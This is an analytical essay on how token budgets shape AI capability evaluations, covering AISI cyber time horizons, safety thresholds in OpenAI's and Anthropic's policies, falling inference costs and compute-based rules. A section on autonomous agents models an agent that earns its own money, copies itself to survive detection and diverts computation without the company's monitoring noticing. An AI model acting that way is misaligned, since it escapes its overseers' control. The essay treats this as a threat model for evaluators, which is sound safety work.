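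Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a somewhat stronger effect on its own set of 291 cyber tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the 50% horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the budget went from 2 million to 10 million tokens, or about 70% for each doubling of the budget.

The frontier's gain is only partly inference scaling in Redwood Research's sense. The token budget grew twentyfold while the time horizon grew sevenfold, so the tokens available per human hour of horizon nearly tripled, from 1.25 million at the smaller cap to about 3.6 million at the larger one.

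Even so, the agents remained cheap compared with people. At $150 an hour, a person would cost $2,100 for 14 hours of work. The most expensive 50-million-token run in AISI's March tests cost under $60, less than 3% of that.

### A faster trend at the larger cap

For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens than with a cap of 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger cap and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one.

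The choice of models matters about as much as the choice of budget. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, or about 143 days, also with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. That estimate went back to late 2024 and did not include Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, both of which beat the trend. The estimate later fell to between 67 and 91 days under the same cap.

The two trends probably haven't always differed this much. If the horizon at the smaller cap doubles every 79 days, the middle of The Decoder's range, and the other trend is 60% steeper, the gap between them grows by 0.6 doublings every 79 days. The present sevenfold gap is 2.8 doublings, so it would have taken about a year to open up. A year earlier, the extra tokens would therefore have added almost nothing to the frontier's horizon, which roughly fits AISI's observation that larger budgets rarely changed results until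 late 2025.

If the power law holds, the trends can't keep moving apart. Once models are good enough that tokens are the only limit at both caps, the horizon at the larger cap will be 20 to 72 times as long as at the smaller one, and the ratio will stop growing. At the present rate, the ratio would reach that range in roughly 7 to 15 months. After that, horizons at both caps would grow only as fast as agents learned to use fewer tokens. The 60% difference is therefore a poor basis for a long forecast, though it is good evidence that the small cap has recently hidden progress.

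### When a cap keeps a test informative

In its May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI defends its small cap, though it acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do. Without the cap, success rates on the short cyber tasks were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons. That calculation requires tasks that the agent fails, and the suite had too few. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours.

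The cap makes long tasks harder by limiting the tokens available for them, so the suite can still distinguish models that would otherwise all score close to 100%. Under this cap, AISI put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. The estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

But by May the cap of 2.5 million tokens barely limited the best models. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt under the cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under the cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt once the cap was removed.

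These results are hard to reconcile with the July estimate of a two-hour frontier horizon at the same cap. A model that always solves the longest tasks should have a much longer 80% horizon, unless it often fails shorter ones. The July figure may come from a trend line that the two models exceed, or the fitting method may have lowered it. AISI doesn't explain the difference. The 14-hour horizon at 50 million tokens also warrants caution, because the longest task in the suite in May was 12 hours.

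Harder tasks can make a test informative without a small cap, but they need large budgets. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (December 2026) reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra broke into the company's research systems in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A 50-million-token cap would have made at least half of its successful runs fail.

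### The 25% gain on software benchmarks

The July post seems to contradict the paper behind it on software engineering. AISI says raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. McFadyen and colleagues found gains of only 1.3 and 0.3 percentage points beyond typical budgets on the same benchmarks.

The two figures cover different parts of the curve. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that published evaluations allow between 932,000 and 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench, and between 473,000 and 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. They count gains from the top of each range. On SWE-Bench Pro, they therefore measure gains between 16 million and 30 million tokens, entirely above the part the July figure covers. On TerminalBench, the two figures overlap only between 7.3 million and 10 million tokens.

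The 25% also appears to be a relative increase rather than a gain in percentage points. In the paper, the FrontierMath average rose by 11.7 points between 1 million and 10 million tokens, to about 62%. That is a relative increase of 23%, close to the 22% in the July post for mathematics and academic tasks. Success on the two software benchmarks ended at about 66% and 67%, so a relative increase of 25% would be about 13 points.

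An evaluator who allows only 1 million tokens on these software tasks therefore misses a lot of what agents can do, but raising a budget that is already 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro would reveal very little more. The July post's claim that TerminalBench scores keep improving at ten times the usual budget is correct only if the usual budget is at the low end of those published.

### How far the relation between tokens and time holds

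AISI has tested the power law only on cyber and software tasks, and says work on the exponent is forthcoming. It also warns that tasks vary widely around the trend. The Last Ones needed at least 1.5 million tokens per human hour, while Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in the short suite with at most about 310,000. The time a human takes on a single task therefore gives only a rough idea of the token budget it needs.

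The fitted exponent may also be too low. A task has a minimum token count only if some agent solved it, so the data omit any task that needed more tokens than the evaluators allowed. Most of the missing tasks are probably long, and leaving them out makes long tasks appear to need fewer tokens than they do. AISI's rule of thumb, that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long one takes billions, rises faster than its fit. With an exponent of 1 and 3 million tokens for an hour-long task, a 40-hour task would need only 120 million.

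Two studies of other kinds of problems give exponents on either side of 1. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared models' tokens per correct answer with the times of the five fastest human solvers on a public collection of mathematical programming problems. Most exponents were below 1, including those of the strongest models, but the comparison included only problems that a model already solved fairly reliably. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, found that tasks that took humans ten times as long took about 15 times as many reasoning tokens, an exponent of about 1.2. If the exponent is above 1, a cap becomes restrictive sooner than the invented example suggests.

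Larger budgets may also lengthen time horizons less outside cybersecurity. METR found a smaller effect when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on METR's own tasks, though newer models might gain more.

AISI's two-hour horizon for frontier models on cyber tasks can't be compared directly with the 2 hours 17 minutes that METR gave GPT-5, because AISI's figure is for an 80% success rate and METR's is for its usual 50%. If the gap between 80% and 50% horizons were the same as Kwa and colleagues found on METR's tasks, AISI's two hours would correspond to 8 to 12 hours at 50%. Doubling times at the same success rate are easier to compare. AISI calculated that METR's 80% horizons had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, compared with 4.7 months for its own, although the tasks, models and token limits differed.

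## Which budget suits a safety threshold

The right budget for a safety test depends on who could cause the harm, how much they could spend, how often they could try and whether they would know which attempt had worked. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It requires safeguards before release for models that reach the High level, and also during development for models that reach the Critical level. The people who might use these capabilities range from novices with basic technical training to OpenAI's own researchers, so one token budget can't suit every threshold.

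### Attackers with little money

A model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could get from tools available in 2021. A fixed budget of a few hundred dollars is a reasonable match for novices, and a success that costs $1 million is only weak evidence of what they could do.

But a low success rate at that budget isn't reassuring if many people might try and one success is enough. If 1,000 people each make one attempt with a 0.1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. An evaluator who makes 100 runs at the same budget has a 90% chance of seeing no successes. Being 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a success, which would cost $300,000 at $100 a run.

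A low budget also misses results that are expensive to find but cheap to copy. A criminal group could spend $50,000 finding a flaw in widely used software, then sell the attack code to 100 others for $500 each. None of the buyers could have found the flaw for $500. For code or written instructions, the budget should therefore be based on what the richest person or group likely to share the result could spend.

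In evaluations involving physical weapons, giving a model repeated attempts can make it look more dangerous than it is. A novice who gets 50 versions of a laboratory procedure can't tell which one works without trying them. Each trial takes time and materials, and suspicious orders may attract attention. Evaluators should count only as many attempts as a novice could test, and shouldn't let an expert pick the best version.

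### States and large groups

In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold to its Responsible Scaling Policy for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states (Anthropic, 2026). Such a programme could afford the multimillion-dollar runs that Noam Brown wants safety evaluations to anticipate.

A large budget also suits part of OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model can reach this threshold by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and developing working attacks on them, without human help. An attacker can do this on private copies of the software, where failures cost only money. Because the definition requires success on many systems, one lucky result would not be enough for evaluators to conclude that a model meets it.

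OpenAI's other route to the Critical level is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target. Defenders may notice failed attempts on a live network, so a larger budget may add little. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and ends in detection with probability *d*, an attacker who keeps trying until one of these happens succeeds with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+d}$$

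With a 5% chance of success and a 20% chance of detection per attempt, the attacker succeeds at most 20% of the time, however much it spends. Ten attempts already give it a 19% chance. On a private copy with no defenders, ten attempts would succeed 40% of the time and 100 attempts over 99%. For this threshold, adding realistic defenders to the test may matter more than adding tokens.

States can also employ experts. If a model needs $5 million to do what a state's own specialists could do for $1 million, it adds little unless it is faster or easier to keep secret. When OpenAI decides which risks to track, it similarly asks whether the same actor could already have caused the harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in 2021. Comparing a model's cost with the cost of human experts is therefore useful for a state that has those experts, but not for a group that can't recruit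 them.

### Automated AI research

Cost parity fits the self-improvement threshold best because an AI developer can choose between paying researchers and paying for agents. To reach OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, a model must have the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with those researchers' position in 2024. If such an engineer cost $300,000 a year, cost parity would allow that much a year for each researcher's agents.

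Some of Anthropic's tests have a human baseline, such as the 8-hour and 40-hour targets for Claude Opus 5. The company's early autonomy tests aimed at tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The budget for such tests should include the cost of experiments run by both humans and agents, since experiments accounted for most of the agents' spending in METR's NanoGPT runs.

Even a good cost comparison can't show how much faster a whole research programme would go, and Anthropic's threshold is about pace. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic described fitting two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In April 2026 it clarified that this means doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity.

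Progress can speed up much less than researchers' productivity does. Suppose a project takes ten months, with four months of researchers' work and six months of experiments that can't run at the same time. If agents double the researchers' productivity, the project takes eight months, so progress is only 1.25 times as fast. If agents did all the researchers' work instantly, the project would still take six months. To double the pace and finish in five, they would also have to get the same results from fewer or shorter experiments.

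Cost parity can also understate the danger, because a developer may pay more than the human cost to save time. One of OpenAI's definitions of the Critical level is making an improvement as large as the step from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time that step took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. A company might pay three times what human researchers would cost for that, so evaluators should also test agents at several times the human budget. A single good idea can also be enough to pose a danger, because the developer can reuse it in every later model, so the budget should include the cost of the experiments needed to identify it.

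Applying these thresholds still requires a lot of judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

### An agent acting for itself

No one can set a budget in advance for an agent that earns the money to run itself. Its starting budget may matter less than whether it earns more than it spends. OpenAI is studying whether models could survive, copy themselves, resist shutdown and acquire resources, though it doesn't yet treat this as a capability with its own thresholds.

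Suppose an agent starts with $100 and spends all its money on each round of work. If a success costs $10 and brings in $11, its money grows by 10% a round and passes $10,000 after 49 rounds. If a success brings in only $9, the agent has less than a dollar left by then. A modest fall in the price of tokens could turn that loss into a profit, even if the agent's abilities hadn't changed. But pay for the work would probably fall if many agents could do it.

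The agent also has to avoid being shut down. If it had a 5% chance of being detected in each round, it would have only an 8% chance of lasting 49 rounds. But if 20 agents ran independently, the chance that at least one lasted that long would be 82%. A test of a single agent would therefore understate the risk from one that can copy itself, unless defenders who found one copy could easily find the rest.

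For an agent that steals computing power or already works inside a company, the budget should be the amount of computation it can use before someone notices, rather than the amount its earnings could buy. Evaluators can measure this by giving the agent a legitimate job and a large allowance, then testing how much computation it can divert without the company's monitoring detecting it.

### What the developers' policies specify

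OpenAI says its evaluations should approximate everything that the adversary in its threat model could get from the model. Its evaluators use the most capable system settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI also treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because scaffolds and other techniques keep improving.

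These are good principles, but OpenAI's description of its evaluations gives no token budget, spending limit or number of attempts. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the policy, also notes that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the tests. Using the most capable settings doesn't remove the need to specify a budget, because a higher reasoning effort leaves fewer turns under a fixed cap and could even lower the score.

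OpenAI also sets performance levels in advance that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold. Such a level is only well defined for a stated budget, because a model can pass it just by getting a larger token cap, as AISI's time horizons show.

An unstated budget matters much less when the model succeeds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI explained the level in terms of tools, access and the ability to work without human guidance. Since the definition has no cost limit, success at any budget is evidence that a model has reached the level, but a finding that a model is below it needs a stated budget.

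In its October 2024 review, Anthropic said that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-n, but that the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. A member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote in a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that the tests had significantly underestimated the models' capabilities, but that the models were so far below the thresholds that better testing was unlikely to change the conclusion.

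That defence was reasonable for weak models, and an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy models that were "sufficiently far away" from its thresholds. It is much less convincing for models near a threshold, where a larger budget could easily close the gap.

OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and investigates more deeply when it needs more evidence. It could use low and moderate budgets for the automated tests and reserve very large ones for the investigations. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of its framework. For each threshold, the new version could state the assumed attacker, the most they could spend, the number of attempts, who selects the result and whether detection ends the run.

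### How falling prices date a finding

If a dangerous result costs $100,000, a developer may reasonably conclude that people with $1,000 can't get it. That conclusion holds only for a limited time, because costs fall. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about five to ten each year from April 2024 to November 2025. Cost here means the number of tokens each model used multiplied by the cheapest available price.

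By contrast, the cost of getting the best available score rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the leading models were larger and reasoned for longer. A new capability can therefore be expensive when it first appears and become cheap soon after. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

Epoch AI's estimates of the fall are mostly steeper. Its earlier work found that the price per token for equal performance fell by 9 to 900 times a year, with a median of 50. But newer reasoning models often use more tokens, which reduces the saving on a whole task. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated a fall of 13 times a year, using a measure that includes token use. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the cost of a newly reached level of performance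 fell by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter after two years.

Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives an extreme example from the same Epoch report. OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004, about 725 times less.

Researchers who track the whole market find much slower price falls. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares the list prices of hundreds of models with their estimated capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, with no clear fall in the last seven months. Zhu also reported a result for the price of completed tasks, but withdrew it in the November version. The data can't show whether that price rose or fell, partly because each model's token use was measured only once, in mid-2026.

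Zhu's results don't contradict Epoch's, since only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier are in Zhu's data on completed tasks. Zhu's index covers a broad range of models on sale, while Epoch assumes a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that can do the job. An attacker choosing a tool is more like Epoch's buyer.

If the cost of a result is now *C* and falls by a factor of *g* each year, the time until someone with budget *B* can afford it is

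$$t=\frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln g}$$

For a $100,000 result and an attacker with $1,000, the different estimates give these times:

| Source of the rate | Annual fall | Cost after one year | Time to reach $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cost per result | 13 times | $7,700 | 1.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, upper figure | 10 times | $10,000 | 2.0 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lower figure | 5 times | $20,000 | 2.9 years |
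| Zhu, price per token | 1.7 times | $60,000 | 9.0 years |

If the cost falls by a factor of five to ten each year, the developer has two to three years before the result becomes cheap. A newly achieved result might become cheap sooner. If its cost kept falling at Epoch's initial rate of 66% a quarter, it would cost about $1,300 after one year.

The trends may not apply to dangerous agent tasks. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, science questions and games, and developers may train models specifically for such tests. The closest thing to an agent task in Gundlach and colleagues' data is SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, for which they had only 13 observations on the cost frontier. They estimated that the cost fell 4.7-fold a year, with a 90% interval from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost 50%.

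Part of the fall also comes from companies competing on price, which wouldn't help a state running models on its own processors. Gundlach and colleagues' figures for open models fit that case better, because competition leaves less profit in the prices of those models. Their cost fell about 4.6-fold a year on both science and mathematics questions. At that rate, the cost of the $100,000 result would take three years to fall to $1,000.

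Most of the improvement comes from new models, not from price cuts on old ones. Zhu found that the list prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year. A model that is too expensive for a poor attacker may therefore stay that way for years, while another model makes the same capability affordable within months.

If a smaller model is derived from a larger one that didn't reach the High level, OpenAI ordinarily requires no further safety measures for the smaller model unless it has reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. Suppose the original needed $100,000 to help a novice make a weapon, and the smaller model can give the same help for $500. The smaller model isn't more capable in the usual sense, but the novices the threshold is meant to cover can now afford its help. A large fall in cost should therefore also trigger a new test.

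### Thresholds set in training compute

Some rules treat training compute as a rough measure of a model's capability. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how the company's practices align with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's law on frontier models. According to OpenAI, this policy depends on legal compute thresholds, while its separate Preparedness Framework doesn't.

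A technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an international agreement with much stricter limits. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and require approval and oversight above 10<sup>22</sup>. Users could bypass such limits if they could get the same capability by running a smaller model for longer.

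In an analysis for MIRI that doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla estimated how far this substitution can go. A model trained with about 10<sup>25</sup> operations needed 111,300 tokens to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, while one trained with a tenth as much computation needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, but the token counts he gives differ by a factor of only about 14.

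Counting tokens overstates how much more computation the smaller model needs to match the larger model's score, because the smaller model uses less computation per token. If computation per token grows with the square root of training compute, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, the smaller model uses about a third as much per token and would need five to eight times as much in total.

Inference compute can replace training compute only up to a point. In every release period Ruiloba Portilla examined, performance eventually stopped improving as token budgets grew, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given budget. Ord worried that inference could make a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP as capable as one trained with 1,000 times as much compute. If the same trade-off held at every step, closing that gap would take about 3,000 to 16,000 times as many tokens, and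 the model's performance would probably stop improving long before that point.

On harder tasks, extra tokens may do less to help a smaller model catch up with a larger one. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open OpenAI models, one trained with nine times as much computation as the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests the use of tools in conversations with customers, the smaller model gained more. Each estimate of these gains comes from only two reasoning settings, so the exact ratios are unreliable.

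Training compute is still a useful way to decide which models need testing, but the threshold should be low enough to allow for extra inference compute. If regulators want to control the capabilities of a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and users of smaller models can afford 14 to 25 times the usual number of tokens, the threshold should be nearer 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

The same trade-off could use up a developer's safety margin. Anthropic's original policy called for a buffer large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. If "scale" refers to training compute, using 8 to 12 times as many tokens as the evaluators did could have an effect similar to that increase. AISI and Irregular found that recent models could benefit from 10 to 50 times the usual token budget on cyber tasks.

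Ruiloba Portilla's analysis doesn't include repeated attempts. The room for substitution could therefore be larger on tasks with a reliable checker, such as finding software flaws, than on science questions.

Developers can also use inference to improve training, by running a permitted model at great length, keeping its best solutions and training another model of similar size on them. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running one group of benchmarks fell by a median factor of 73 a year, which would make such data much cheaper to produce. Other ways of averaging the same data give factors from 27 to 32,000. The analysis can't show whether companies are using this method to get round limits on training compute. But a threshold that counts only the final training run would leave out the compute used to create its data, so regulators would need to count that as well.
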